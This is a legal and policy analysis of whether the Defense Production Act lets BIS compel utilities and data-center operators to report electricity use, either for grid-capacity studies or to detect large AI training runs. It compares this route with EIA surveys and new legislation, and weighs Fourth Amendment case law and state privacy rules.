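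Congress brought utilities into the Act gradually. According to Mehra, the 1950 definition of national defense covered only military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the Cato Institute, criticizes this "ever-expanding definition of national defense". That may be a good reason for Congress to narrow the definition, but a court has to apply the current one, which includes energy production.

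Section 705 is harder to apply when the government wants a utility's records to detect AI training, because the utility would be reporting on someone else's activity. A developer's test results describe a product that the armed forces might use, but a record of one customer's electricity use shows little about whether the utility can supply enough power, and nothing directly about an AI model.

If an official questions a utility in order to find AI training runs, it hardly matters that the Act covers electricity. The utility's connection to national defense comes from producing and delivering power, and a search for training runs is not about either. An official could ask a water company about a data center's cooling water for the same reason.

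Mehra also argues that the President cannot use the Act for a shortage confined to one region or industry unless it has wider consequences for national defense. This limit could affect regional surveys, but it would not be a problem for a national survey, or for a utility that serves a naval shipyard or dozens of large data centers. It might be a problem if the government singled out a small rural cooperative with one data center.

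### Two drafts of the same request

Suppose BIS wants every utility to list its customers with an average load above 5 megawatts. For each one, the utility must give the name, address, type of business, monthly energy use and highest monthly load over the past three years. BIS has to define the purpose beforehand, and it could write either of these:

- **Capacity draft:** to assess whether the electricity supply can support defense production and military computing over the next three years, and where shortages of transformers or power lines would prevent it.
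- **Detection draft:** to identify sites that may be training AI models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The two drafts ask for exactly the same figures, but they fare very differently against the critics' arguments.

| Objection | Capacity draft | Detection draft |
|---|---|---|
| The information must serve the administration of the DPA | Survives, because the results could guide spending on the grid under Title III | Probably fails unless BIS can connect the training runs to a function under the Act |
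| Section 705 allows industry studies, not monitoring | Survives as a study of industrial capacity | Probably fails, because BIS is looking for particular companies' activities |
| Major questions doctrine | Probably survives | Probably survives as a single survey, but is at serious risk as a permanent system |
| No deference after *Loper Bright* | Survives if the court agrees that energy supply is within the Act's definitions | At risk, because BIS needs a broad reading of "directly related activity" |
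| The information must be relevant to a lawful purpose | Survives, although BIS may have to justify asking for customers' names | The figures are relevant to the purpose, but the purpose may not be lawful under the Act |

Mehra proposes that a new order on AI should have a concrete connection to national defense capabilities, a specific and identifiable threat, and measures tied to tangible defense needs. The capacity draft could meet all three requirements if BIS named the military programs that needed electricity and the equipment that was scarce. A general statement about competition with China would not be enough.

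Mehra takes the requirement of a concrete connection from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order by President Clinton about government contractors. According to Mehra, the court emphasized that the order had to be connected to the purposes of the law Clinton relied on. But the court struck the order down because it conflicted with federal labor law. *Reich* therefore supports Mehra's test only indirectly, and a court might apply a looser one.

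BIS could improve the detection draft by naming a more specific threat, such as foreign-controlled companies using American data centers to train models for attacks on defense networks. That threat fits the Act's definition of national defense, and Mehra accepts that the President may respond to such cyber threats. The revised draft would have a reasonable chance in court, but BIS would still have to explain why it needed load data on every paper mill above 5 megawatts and what it would do under the DPA when it found a suspicious site.

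Small changes could also weaken the capacity draft. BIS could easily justify asking for hourly readings, because a utility has to meet demand in the busiest hour as well as on average, but it could not easily justify asking every data center for two readings a second. It might get a sample of such readings from a few sites if it were studying how the rapid power swings of AI training affect the grid. But if the form asked whether a customer had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, BIS's claim to be studying electricity supply would be hard to believe.

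A judge might question whether the stated purpose is the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found that the law allowed Commerce to add a citizenship question to the census, but it rejected the department's explanation for doing so because the evidence showed that the explanation was contrived. A court could reject the stated purpose of the capacity draft for the same reason if internal emails showed that officials only wanted to find training runs. The 5-megawatt cutoff could also undermine the stated purpose if BIS had chosen it to catch small clusters of efficient chips.

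Even if BIS's real aim were to study electricity supply, other officials might use the results to look for undeclared training clusters. Section 705 does not expressly stop agencies from sharing the answers. A utility's lawyers could ask BIS to promise in writing to use the figures only for the capacity study. Without that promise, an analyst could later search the figures for customers with the steady load of a training cluster.

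## The case for an energy survey or a new law instead

A utility that answered a BIS survey would have to trust BIS to use its figures only for the stated study. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) can back that kind of promise with a criminal statute. This is one reason to think the government should collect data-center energy figures through the EIA or through a law that Congress writes for the purpose, regardless of what Section 705 allows.

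Hardly anyone has argued for an energy survey or a new law as an alternative to the DPA. Most people who want better energy figures are worried about electricity bills and have no particular interest in AI training. In a 2026 letter published by Senator Warren's office, senators told the EIA that better data would support policies to keep large companies from raising families' electricity costs. They noted that the EIA, in its January forecast, had named data centers as the "driving factor" behind growing demand.

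Still, the EIA's legal position is simpler than BIS's. Its compulsory surveys rest on the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, which requires companies engaged in "major energy consumption" to supply the reports and records the agency needs for its work on energy. Unlike BIS, the EIA wouldn't have to explain what a landlord's electricity use has to do with national defense.

The EIA also has experience with regular reporting. EIA (2025) counted ten electric power surveys run by the agency, including annual and monthly surveys and one daily survey. BIS, by contrast, has described its own surveys as one-time exercises.

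### From three pilots to Form EIA-872

In March, the EIA opened three voluntary pilots, covering Texas, Washington State, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC area. It sent a web survey to companies in the two states and interviewed those in the Virginia and DC area in person. According to the agency's release, the EIA asked about energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, servers, and cooling.

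EIA told Senator Warren in its reply that it wanted to learn which questions would produce good data before requiring answers, and that voluntary pilots were the cheapest way to do this. It asked for the first answers by May and expected to finish a second group of pilots by September 30. It does not seem to have published results from any of the pilots.

On November 27 the agency proposed a national survey in the Federal Register, using a new Form EIA-872. The survey would cover every data center whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least one megawatt. According to Voltgrid News' account of the notice, the agency expects 1,400 respondents to file once a year and spend a total of 12,200 hours on it. That is about 8.7 hours, or $827, per respondent, less than half the time BIS allowed for its drug survey.

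In the notice, the EIA described the questions as covering energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics", but did not list them. According to a Taiwanese news report that cites the legal news site JD Supra, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), the definition of a data center includes a building, or a clearly separate area, that houses servers, storage and networking equipment, along with the backup power and cooling that support them. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling also counts. A colocation provider would therefore presumably report on a whole building, and the energy use of a developer renting one hall would be included in the total but not reported separately.

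The public can comment until January 26, 2027. The agency would then need approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which normally involves a second, shorter comment period. The agency plans to run the survey in 2027 and ask about energy use in 2026.

#### Whether companies would have to answer

The EIA did not say in the notice whether filing would be mandatory, and its related surveys differ on this. The agency has long required manufacturers to answer their energy survey, which it proposed in May to conduct annually (EIA, 2026). But it has let commercial building owners decline theirs, and it describes the data-center form as part of its commercial statistics.

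The EIA probably intends to make companies file, and the 1974 law gives it the power to do so, but it has not committed to it. The best evidence of its intent is its reply to Senator Warren, in which it wrote that it planned to develop a mandatory survey after the pilots. TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* (2026) had also reported in April that the agency was moving toward a mandatory survey.

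Whether filing is mandatory also matters for the DPA. If it were voluntary and a third of operators ignored the form, BIS could reasonably say the data were inadequate.

### Testing the existing-data condition

The existing-data condition, which stops BIS from compelling data that another agency can already supply, is currently hardly an obstacle. BIS could document the gap by including in its file the EIA's statement that no source comprehensively measures energy use at data centers.

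BIS does not appear to have published its reasoning on this condition for any particular survey. Its rules require staff to check for duplication, and every agency must describe these checks when it asks OMB to approve a form. But BIS has a standing approval for its industry surveys, so it can probably rely on a general description. A company that received a data-center questionnaire would struggle to find out which files BIS had searched. If the company went to court, BIS would have to describe its search more specifically.

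#### What grid operators know

The EIA's statement leaves open the possibility that someone has the information BIS wants. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, is the most likely candidate because its territory includes Northern Virginia. In July it proposed a registry of large electricity users, whose power it could curtail during shortages (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has since approved a requirement that utilities report customers of 50 megawatts or more to the registry, according to 商傳媒.

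In November, PJM and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, each sent FERC further proposals about computing loads, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). NERC's proposed standards would apply to data centers of at least 50 megawatts on high-voltage connections.

A 50-megawatt cutoff would cover an H100 cluster just large enough to reach the threshold. It would barely cover a Rubin cluster just large enough to reach the threshold in 16-bit operations, which averages 50 megawatts at a typical load. It would miss smaller Rubin clusters that reach the threshold only in 8-bit or 4-bit operations.

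PJM is also a private organization, so a court might not count its registry as data from a "responsible agency" unless FERC had a copy. At most, BIS would have to look at the registry before asking PJM's utilities to name their largest customers, and it could still ask them to name the smaller ones.

#### After the first EIA survey

A completed EIA survey would be authoritative, but whether it would be adequate and available depends on what BIS wants to ask.

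| What BIS might ask for | What the EIA would have | Would the condition block the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers' total electricity use | A published total | Probably |
| One site's electricity use for the year | The figure, in confidential files | Probably not |
| One site's monthly energy and highest load | Possibly nothing, depending on the final form | Probably not |
| One tenant's electricity use | Probably nothing, because the form covers facilities | No |
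| Demand expected over the next three years | Probably nothing, because the form covers the previous year | No |

The published totals would help somewhat in studying whether the electricity supply can support defense production. But BIS usually asks for three years of history, and the EIA would not have that until it had run the survey in 2027, 2028 and 2029. Totals also cannot show whether a particular shipyard shares a substation with a new data center.

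Annual figures would be a poor way to check clusters even if BIS could see them for each site. A threshold cluster of Rubin chips that ran at full power for 90 days and then shut down would use 135,000 megawatt-hours in the year, about the same as a site a quarter of the size that ran all year. The EIA would also not learn about a training run in January 2026 until at least a year later.

#### Whether confidential data are "available"

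The harder case is in the table's second row, where the EIA has the exact figure BIS wants but cannot release it. The EIA plans to collect the answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018, which lets it use them only for statistical purposes. Those purposes exclude regulation and law enforcement. The EIA could not give BIS a named company's figures without the company's informed consent. An EIA employee who willfully disclosed them without that consent could go to prison for up to five years, compared with one year for an official who breaks the confidentiality rule in Section 705.

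Outside researchers can apply to use some of the EIA's confidential data. The agency expects about 20 people a year to complete its security agreements, and they may have to pass a background check, according to PRIA's *EIA Invites Comments on Safeguarding Confidential Energy Data*. A BIS economist who got through that process could perhaps use the data to study how data centers differ by region, but could not use it to decide which site to inspect.

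BIS has claimed since 2015 that it may ask for information another agency has but cannot share, and the EIA's files would qualify. A court would probably agree with BIS, since information that the law forbids an agency to release is not "available" from it in any ordinary sense.

However, an operator that filed with the EIA and then received a BIS form could fairly complain about having to answer the same question twice, which Congress presumably wrote the condition to prevent. It might also doubt the EIA's promise to keep its answers secret.

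The Supreme Court dealt with a similar complaint in *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961). It let the Federal Trade Commission demand a company's own file copies of its census forms, because the secrecy law restricted the officials who received the forms, not the copies the company kept. Congress soon changed the law to protect those copies, but not the business records companies use to fill in the forms, and an operator's meter readings are ordinary business records.

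BIS also would not have to wait for a survey that the EIA has only planned, since such a survey does not yet supply any data. OMB might disagree, because the Paperwork Reduction Act tells agencies to avoid unnecessary duplication and allows OMB to choose one agency to collect information for several. OMB could ask BIS to hold off, or ask the EIA to add a question about each site's highest load. Adding the question would improve the statistics, but it would not give BIS any individual site's answer.

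### What Congress has done so far

Congress has just passed a law that may affect the existing-data condition more than Form EIA-872 does. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act mostly concerns permits for energy projects and other infrastructure. But the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a version its sponsors drafted to replace the text of an unrelated tax bill, has a section headed "Collection of data on computational load entities". President Trump signed the Act on December 3, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

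The Act requires the EIA to revise its Form 861 to cover computing sites, according to 商傳媒. Form 861 is the annual form on which utilities report their sales, revenue and number of customers. Utilities now usually count a data center's electricity as commercial sales, along with that of shops and offices. Unlike Form EIA-872, the revised form would cover the companies that own the billing meters.

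The survey's usefulness for finding undeclared clusters depends heavily on how the EIA writes the new questions. If it asks each utility for one combined figure, a single number will cover dozens of Virginia data centers. If it asks for each site's annual use, the result will be close to the list of large customers an official would need, though with yearly instead of monthly figures.

The EIA also publishes most of Form 861 under each utility's name and does not promise to use the data only for statistics. If site-level figures went into the public part, BIS could look them up, and the condition would probably stop it from demanding them under Section 705. BIS could still ask for monthly readings.

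The Act does not seem to show that Congress has chosen the EIA over BIS to collect this information, though critics of the broad reading may argue that it does. Congress often gives two agencies overlapping powers, and courts are reluctant to find that a new law has narrowed an old one without saying so. But the Act does make it harder for BIS to argue that it has to use the DPA because no other law applies.

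#### Bills that have not passed

The Data Center Oversight Act would go much further. Representative Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it on October 29. Edwards (2026) reported in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* that operators would have to disclose who owns each facility, how much energy and water it uses, and what supplying it could cost other customers. The EIA would publish the information. A company that failed to report or gave misleading answers could be fined up to $1 million a day, compared with a maximum fine of $10,000 under Section 705.

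An older bill, the Clean Cloud Act, would cover both data centers and the utilities that serve them. Representative Stephen Cohen introduced it in November 2025, according to the bill tracker congress.wiki. Facilities with more than 100 kilowatts of computing equipment would report their location, electricity use, on-site generation and power contracts every year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which would work with the EIA. Since 100 kilowatts can power about 78 H100s, the bill would cover every threshold cluster by a wide margin, but it would miss the groups of 16 chips that Parshall's research is meant to find. The bill had made no recorded progress by May 2026.

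The House has also passed a bipartisan bill to improve forecasts of electricity demand, according to *Better Load Forecasting Essential to Meeting Data Center Demand, Protecting Ratepayers* (2026), a September statement from EPSA, a trade association of power producers. The bill could help planners better estimate how many proposed data centers will be built, but officials cannot learn from a forecast what an existing data center is doing.

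There is much less legislation on computing power itself. The closest bill is probably the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to give the Energy Department information for a testing program. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber, and it is mainly about models. No bill in this Congress seems to revive the 2023 order's requirement that owners of large clusters report their location and computing power.

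All the unfinished bills will die when this Congress ends on January 3, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Whether legislation is too slow

Supporters of using the DPA can cite the Clean Cloud Act as evidence that waiting for Congress would delay reporting indefinitely. AI hardware would keep changing in the meantime.

The permitting law is a counterexample. Four senators introduced it on September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), and it became law 64 days later, even though it split House Democrats, as CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026) reported. But Congress had been arguing about permits for years, and the data section was a small part of a large bargain. A bill that only monitored AI clusters would not have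 the same coalition behind it.

A new law also takes time to produce data. The EIA will have to draft the changes to Form 861, take comments and obtain OMB's approval, and utilities will then need time to identify which customers are computing sites. The first figures may not arrive until 2028.

BIS would be faster, but perhaps by less than its supporters expect. Its studies usually take 12 to 18 months, so one that began this month would finish between December 2027 and June 2028. BIS would see individual answers much sooner, and those matter most for checking clusters. For a study of the national electricity supply, BIS might finish only a few months before the EIA.

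### Whether energy data can support oversight

The objection that statistics cannot identify a facility is right about Form EIA-872, which is useless for finding a cluster. If the published total for Virginia rose by 150 megawatts, an official would not know which company was responsible. EIA staff who knew could not say, because of the promise of confidentiality that makes companies comfortable with the survey.

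That argument does not hold for legislation in general, because Congress can require reports that name the facility. Under the Clean Air Act, large fossil-fuel power plants already report their hourly emissions and output to the EPA, which publishes the figures for each plant. A data-center law could work the same way, or it could restrict the readings to a few named agencies. It could also settle points that Section 705 leaves open, such as how often a colocation provider must report and who pays if it needs a better meter.

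Congress might want to give that job to an agency other than the EIA. Operators will answer a statistical survey more candidly if they know nobody can use the answers against them. If the EIA began passing site-level figures to officials looking for training runs, some operators would probably report late or understate their figures, and the national totals would become less accurate.

The more serious problem is that these proposals don't ask which chips a site contains, because the senators and representatives behind them mostly want to know about electricity bills, water and the grid. Without that information, even a public list of every data center's electricity use would give little indication of computing power, because chips vary so widely in how much computing they do per watt. The government might therefore get the electricity figures through energy law and use Section 705 only to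 ask cluster owners for the type and number of their chips. The owners already have this information, and utilities would not have to report on their customers.

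## Limits on recurring demands for customers' meter readings

If BIS collected electricity figures itself, it would have to decide how often to ask for them. A company that receives an ordinary industrial base survey answers it only once. Under the rule BIS proposed in 2024, companies would have had to report every quarter without waiting for a survey.

### How often Section 705 lets BIS ask

*Industrial Base Surveys*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) published copy of the Part 702 rules, defines a survey as a request for information that supports an assessment of an industry and "a corresponding study". A quarterly report that supported no particular study would not fit that definition. This is presumably why BIS proposed a separate section, 702.7, for "on-going reporting". BIS argued that advances in AI required it to conduct an "ongoing assessment of the AI industry". As of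 July, Part 702 still ended at section 702.6, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

Section 705 lets the President "require such reports and the keeping of such records" as may be necessary or appropriate, and that sentence does not limit a company to one report. But each report in a series has to be necessary or appropriate, so BIS would struggle to justify a tenth quarterly report if it had stopped using the earlier ones.

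The duty to define scope and purpose first is a tighter limit. If BIS wanted to know whether the grid in Northern Virginia can support military computing through 2029, it could reasonably ask for quarterly reports until then, because the load is growing and the study has an end. Open-ended reporting would be harder to defend, since BIS could hardly define the scope of an inquiry without knowing what it would ask in later years. The 2024 proposal had this weakness because BIS planned to write its questions after receiving each company's notice and did not restrict them to the listed topics.

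The existing-data condition also limits recurring demands, because BIS already has the data in a company's earlier reports. The 2024 proposal therefore asked companies that had answered the January survey to report only additions and changes. BIS would need a site's maximum electrical capacity once, but each quarter's electricity consumption would be new data.

Regular reporting under the DPA has one precedent. Part 701 of BIS's regulations requires American companies that sell weapons abroad to report each year on their offset agreements, in which the seller promises the buyer's country extra benefits such as local manufacturing work. But Congress ordered those reports in a separate provision of the Act, with its own $5 million threshold. An opponent of quarterly electricity reports would argue that when Congress wants regular reports, it requires them explicitly.

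Under the regulations for the Paperwork Reduction Act, OMB also will not approve a form that companies must file more often than quarterly unless the agency shows a substantial need. OMB's approval lasts at most three years, so even a permanent reporting rule would come up for review.

BIS could avoid much of this by repeating a one-time survey. Its surveys usually ask for three years of history, so a new one every third year would produce an unbroken record. Some of the figures would be three years old when BIS received them, which would be fine for a study of the grid but not for checking on a training run.

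#### The reporting schedule and the meter interval

How often a company reports and how finely it measures are separate choices. BIS could use a single survey to ask a utility for three years of 15-minute readings, which is about 105,000 numbers per customer, while a quarterly report could contain just one number.

| Request | Figures per customer per year | How well it fits Section 705 |
|---|---|---|
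| Annual total, in a one-time survey | 1 | Well, because it resembles past surveys |
| Monthly energy and highest load, in quarterly reports | 24 | Reasonably well, if BIS adopts a regulation and ties the reports to a study with an end date |
| 15-minute readings, in one file a year | 35,040 | Less well, because BIS would have to explain why monthly figures are not enough |
| 15-minute readings, sent as the meter records them | 35,040 | Poorly, because a live feed is hard to call a report |

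BIS could instead require utilities and colocation providers to keep their 15-minute data for three years, and ask for a particular hall's data only when it had a reason. This may be better for such fine readings because most of them would never leave the company. Three years is the longest that OMB normally lets an agency make companies keep ordinary business records.

### The Fourth Amendment test for agency demands

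The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, but courts apply it much less strictly to a demand for business records than to a police search of a house. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers resisted subpoenas that the Labor Department had issued to check whether they were obeying federal wage law. The Supreme Court sided with the department and did not require probable cause to believe that anyone had broken the law. It required only that Congress had authorized the investigation, that the purpose was one Congress could order, that the documents were relevant, and that their description was "adequate, but not excessive".

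The Court applied a similar test four years later in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) and let the Federal Trade Commission demand reports on salt producers' prices and terms of sale. Two companies had refused, partly because the Commission had never used its power this way. Justice Jackson wrote that powers Congress has granted "are not lost by being allowed to lie dormant", but he acknowledged that long disuse may call for close scrutiny of whether they exist. BIS could therefore overcome the objection that it has never asked utilities for their customers' meter readings, but it should expect a judge to examine the statute more closely.

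The Court wrote that corporations "can claim no equality with individuals" in their right to privacy, but it recognized a limit on what an agency may demand as a report. One of the salt companies had warned that the Commission might next require carmakers to file automobiles with their reports, and Jackson replied that the power stopped well short of that. A demand for a continuous meter feed is less extreme than a demand for a car, but a company could argue that the feed is surveillance rather than a report.

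A utility that considers a request excessive should first complain to BIS. The salt companies lost partly because they had only denied that the Commission could issue its order and had never asked it to narrow the order. A utility would be in a much better position if it had offered monthly figures, estimated the cost of supplying 35,040 readings per customer, and been refused.

#### Regular reports about customers

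The salt companies were reporting on their own conduct. A closer comparison for utilities is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks keep records on their customers and report cash transactions above $10,000. Those reports were recurring and concerned the banks' customers. However, the law behind the rules expressly provided for reports on currency transactions, while Section 705 does not mention customers or electricity. Two justices in the majority also warned that a significant extension of the reports would raise difficult constitutional questions.

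New York City went further in 2018 with a law requiring home-rental platforms to send it monthly data on all their short-term listings in the city, including hosts' names and addresses. In *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), a federal district judge blocked the law before it took effect. The judge found that the platforms had a Fourth Amendment interest in their own records and that the city probably could not take so many of them without suspicion or a tailored justification. The city later settled and narrowed the law.

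A quarterly list of customers with loads above 5 megawatts looks more like the bank reports, because it has a high threshold and contains few figures. A demand for every commercial customer's interval data looks more like New York's law. The New York decision does not bind other courts, but a utility's lawyers would cite it.

### Review before a company faces penalties

The judge in the Airbnb case relied on *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest registers and show them to the police on demand, and a hotel owner who refused could go to jail immediately. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced penalties. The Court would have accepted a simple procedure in which an officer issues a subpoena and the owner can ask a judge or administrative law judge to quash it.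 It left the duty to keep registers in place, which helps the case for requiring utilities to store their readings.

Section 705 mostly meets this requirement, because a company can raise its objections in the district court before a judge enforces a subpoena.

But Part 702 also makes it a crime to willfully ignore the survey itself, even if BIS has never issued a subpoena. Charging a utility at that stage would probably conflict with *Patel*. Regular reports make the problem worse, because a utility that spent a year challenging a quarterly rule might miss four deadlines, and each could count as a separate offense. In *Morton Salt*, the Court suggested that judges could step in if the government let penalties pile up while avoiding a ruling. BIS could prevent the problem by promising not to seek penalties until a court had ruled on the utility's objections.

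One constitutional advantage of a fixed schedule is that it leaves officials less room to single out a company. The majority in *Patel* worried that police could search the same hotel ten times a day for three months. The Court had previously approved warrantless inspections in some industries partly because they took place regularly. Justice Scalia's dissent mocked this point, noting that ten searches a day would also satisfy a requirement of at least four a year. He was right that a minimum does not prevent harassment, but a quarterly rule also sets a maximum.

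The government could not rely on the looser standard for "closely regulated" industries. The Court counted only liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards among these. Electric utilities are heavily regulated, but mostly to control their prices and keep the power on, and data centers have no comparable history of inspection. An official who wanted to enter a data center and clamp a faster meter to a tenant's cables would need consent, a warrant or some other chance for review beforehand.

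### Household electricity records in two appeals courts

#### Golden Valley

The closest case on utility records is *United States v. Golden Valley Electric Association* (2012), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alaska, California and other western states. Golden Valley, an Alaskan cooperative, serves about 44,000 meters. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) suspected that people at three homes were making and distributing drugs, and served Golden Valley with a subpoena for the customers' names, payment details and power use over about 14 months. The cooperative refused, mainly because its policy was to keep members' records confidential. A district court ordered it to comply, and it did so before appealing.

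The Ninth Circuit sided with the DEA. It found the records relevant, even if power use in Alaska often fluctuates, because growing marijuana indoors takes a lot of electricity. The judges cited a suspected growing site in California where electricity cost between $251 and $687 a month, while the neighbors' bills averaged less than $100. They also held that the DEA did not need probable cause, because Golden Valley owned and held the records and a customer ordinarily has no reasonable expectation of privacy in a company's business records.

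Most of this also applies to data centers, and some of it applies more strongly because a data center is not a home. A utility's billing records for a 100-megawatt customer are business records too. If BIS had authority for its study, a utility would find it difficult to use the Fourth Amendment to resist a request for monthly totals.

The main difference is the number of customers. The DEA named three addresses and suspected each one. Golden Valley compared the DEA's subpoena to an earlier one in which immigration officials sought records on unnamed people at a labor camp that housed 150 families. The Ninth Circuit had quashed that subpoena because the immigration statute did not authorize demands about unidentified people. The court distinguished Golden Valley's case because the DEA's request was "narrow and specific".

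A request for every customer above 5 megawatts is neither. BIS's best answer is that Section 705 expressly authorizes industry studies, which require data from more than a few addresses. That answer works for a study of electricity supply but badly for a search for training runs, because BIS would be looking for unidentified companies, as the immigration officials were looking for unidentified people.

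Golden Valley also had no confidentiality agreement with its customers, and the judges did not decide whether such an agreement might justify resisting a subpoena in some circumstances. Colocation leases and large power contracts often contain confidentiality agreements.

#### Naperville

The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, considered more frequent meter readings in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). Naperville, Illinois, owns its electric utility. It received $11 million in federal money to modernize its grid and replaced residents' meters with smart meters that recorded electricity use every 15 minutes. It kept the readings for up to three years, and residents could not opt out. A group of residents sued the city.

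The Seventh Circuit held that collecting the readings was a search. It relied on *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that police had searched a house by measuring its heat from outside. Smart-meter readings can show which appliances people own, when they are at home and, according to Franklin (2021), whether they prefer to shower at night. The Seventh Circuit also noted that smart meters were not yet in general public use, and Lawfare pointed out at the time that the result could change as they spread.

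The city still won, because the court found the search reasonable. The utility collected the readings to run the grid, not to prosecute people, and the city had promised not to give the readings to the police without a warrant or court order. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city collected data at shorter intervals or made it easier for the police to obtain.

*Naperville* is weak support for a data-center operator that wants to refuse a demand for meter readings. The court's finding of a search depended on the privacy of the home, and the Supreme Court said in *Kyllo* that an industrial complex does not have the same protection. A data center's 15-minute readings may reveal when a company's machines became busy, which is commercially sensitive, but they reveal little about anyone's private life. Pedroza (2023) reads the decision as setting boundaries for organizations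 that start smart-meter programs, whereas BIS would be asking for readings from meters that utilities already have.

The reasons the city won are more useful to an operator. If a court did treat a data center's readings as a search, it would consider who could see them and whether they could lead to a prosecution. A capacity study that kept the readings within BIS would compare well with Naperville's program, but a system that sent them to investigators would not. The judges' warning about shorter intervals would also matter if an inspector wanted to detect training, which would require two readings a second, 1,800 times as many as Naperville collected.

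#### Whether Carpenter changes the answer

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a long record of a person's movements from a phone company. Before then, the government could usually argue that people give up their privacy in whatever they share with a business. The government had obtained 12,898 location points for Carpenter, covering 127 days. An electricity meter that takes a reading every 15 minutes would record 12,192 readings in the same time.

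*Carpenter* probably doesn't protect records of a data center's electricity use, despite the similar numbers. The justices were concerned with what the location points revealed about a person's family, religion and politics. They also described their decision as narrow and expected the government to keep using subpoenas for most business records.

In *Naperville*, the Seventh Circuit cited *Carpenter* in doubting that people accept constant monitoring by choosing to have electricity at home. An AI developer also has little choice about using electricity, although a large one can build its own power plant. BIS would therefore do better to rely on the commercial nature of the records than to claim that the developer volunteered them.

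Since then, courts have mostly ruled for the government when customers, rather than companies, have objected. In *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2022), the Ninth Circuit rejected a scooter rider's challenge to a rule that made rental companies send the city the location of every scooter in near real time. A tenant that objected to its landlord's reports would face the same difficulty, and the landlord may have the better Fourth Amendment claim even though the tenant has more to lose.

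### State privacy rules and confidentiality clauses

States regulate what utilities may do with customers' data, and some of these rules cover businesses as well as homes. California generally prohibits utilities from sharing a customer's electricity consumption data without consent, but makes an exception for disclosures that federal law requires. A California utility could therefore answer a valid BIS survey without breaking state law.

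Texas law provides that meter data belong to the customer. The Ninth Circuit relied on Golden Valley's ownership of its records, so a Texas customer could argue that the case does not apply. The argument is reasonable but probably would not succeed on its own, since the utility still holds the data and uses them for billing. It also would not help most tenants in colocation sites, because the utility's customer there is usually the landlord, who would own the readings.

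Some utility regulators have also used a "15/15" rule for publishing combined figures. A group must contain at least 15 customers, and none may use more than 15 percent of the group's electricity. A large data center can exceed that share of a county's load. A utility under such a rule could not then solve the privacy problem by voluntarily giving BIS a county total, so BIS would have to compel the disclosure.

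Naperville's promise to residents was stricter, because it required a warrant or court order before the utility gave data to outsiders. A BIS survey is neither, so a city with a similar rule for businesses might refuse to answer one until a judge ordered it to.

Oregon tried something similar with medical data, requiring by law a court order before anyone could obtain records from its prescription database. The state refused to answer DEA subpoenas without one, then sued for a ruling on whether federal law overrode its own. In *Oregon Prescription Drug Monitoring Program v. United States Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that it did, because the state's requirement interfered with a subpoena power Congress had created. Section 705 also provides for subpoenas, so BIS would have a strong argument that a local rule cannot add further requirements to them.

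These rules mostly apply to utilities and do not usually cover the meter that a colocation provider installs for a tenant's hall, so the tenant has to rely on its lease. BIS maintains that a survey overrides such private agreements, but the two may rarely conflict in practice, because commercial confidentiality clauses commonly allow disclosures that the law requires, often on the condition that the company warns its customer first.

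Neither Section 705 nor Part 702 prohibits warning a tenant that BIS is collecting its meter readings, so tenants would often know. This is a sensible protection if BIS is studying the grid, since the tenant can correct mistakes or object. But it would weaken any attempt to catch a developer hiding a training run, because the developer could disguise the run or move it elsewhere.

The exception for legally required disclosures also might not protect a provider if a court later ruled that BIS had no authority to request the information. A tenant could then argue that the law had never required the disclosure and sue the provider for breaking the lease.

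### Whether Section 707 would protect the company that answers

Under Section 707 of the Defense Production Act, as printed in the U.S. Code (2023), nobody is liable for damages or penalties for an act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance with a rule, regulation, or order" under the Act. This protection applies even if a court later finds the rule, regulation or order invalid.

Section 707 should protect a utility or colocation provider that answers a BIS survey from a tenant's claim for damages and a state regulator's fine, because Part 702 is a regulation and requires an answer. The same would be true of quarterly reports under a new regulation. Section 707 would not stop the tenant from asking a court to prohibit future disclosures or from taking its business elsewhere.

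Section 707 may not cover a bare subpoena, because it doesn't mention subpoenas. The adjacent Section 706 refers to any "rule, regulation, order, or subpena", which suggests that Congress did not think "order" included a subpoena. This would rarely matter to BIS, since its subpoenas enforce an existing duty under Part 702. It could matter if the Energy Department used Section 705 without writing regulations first, so a cautious utility would ask for a signed order.

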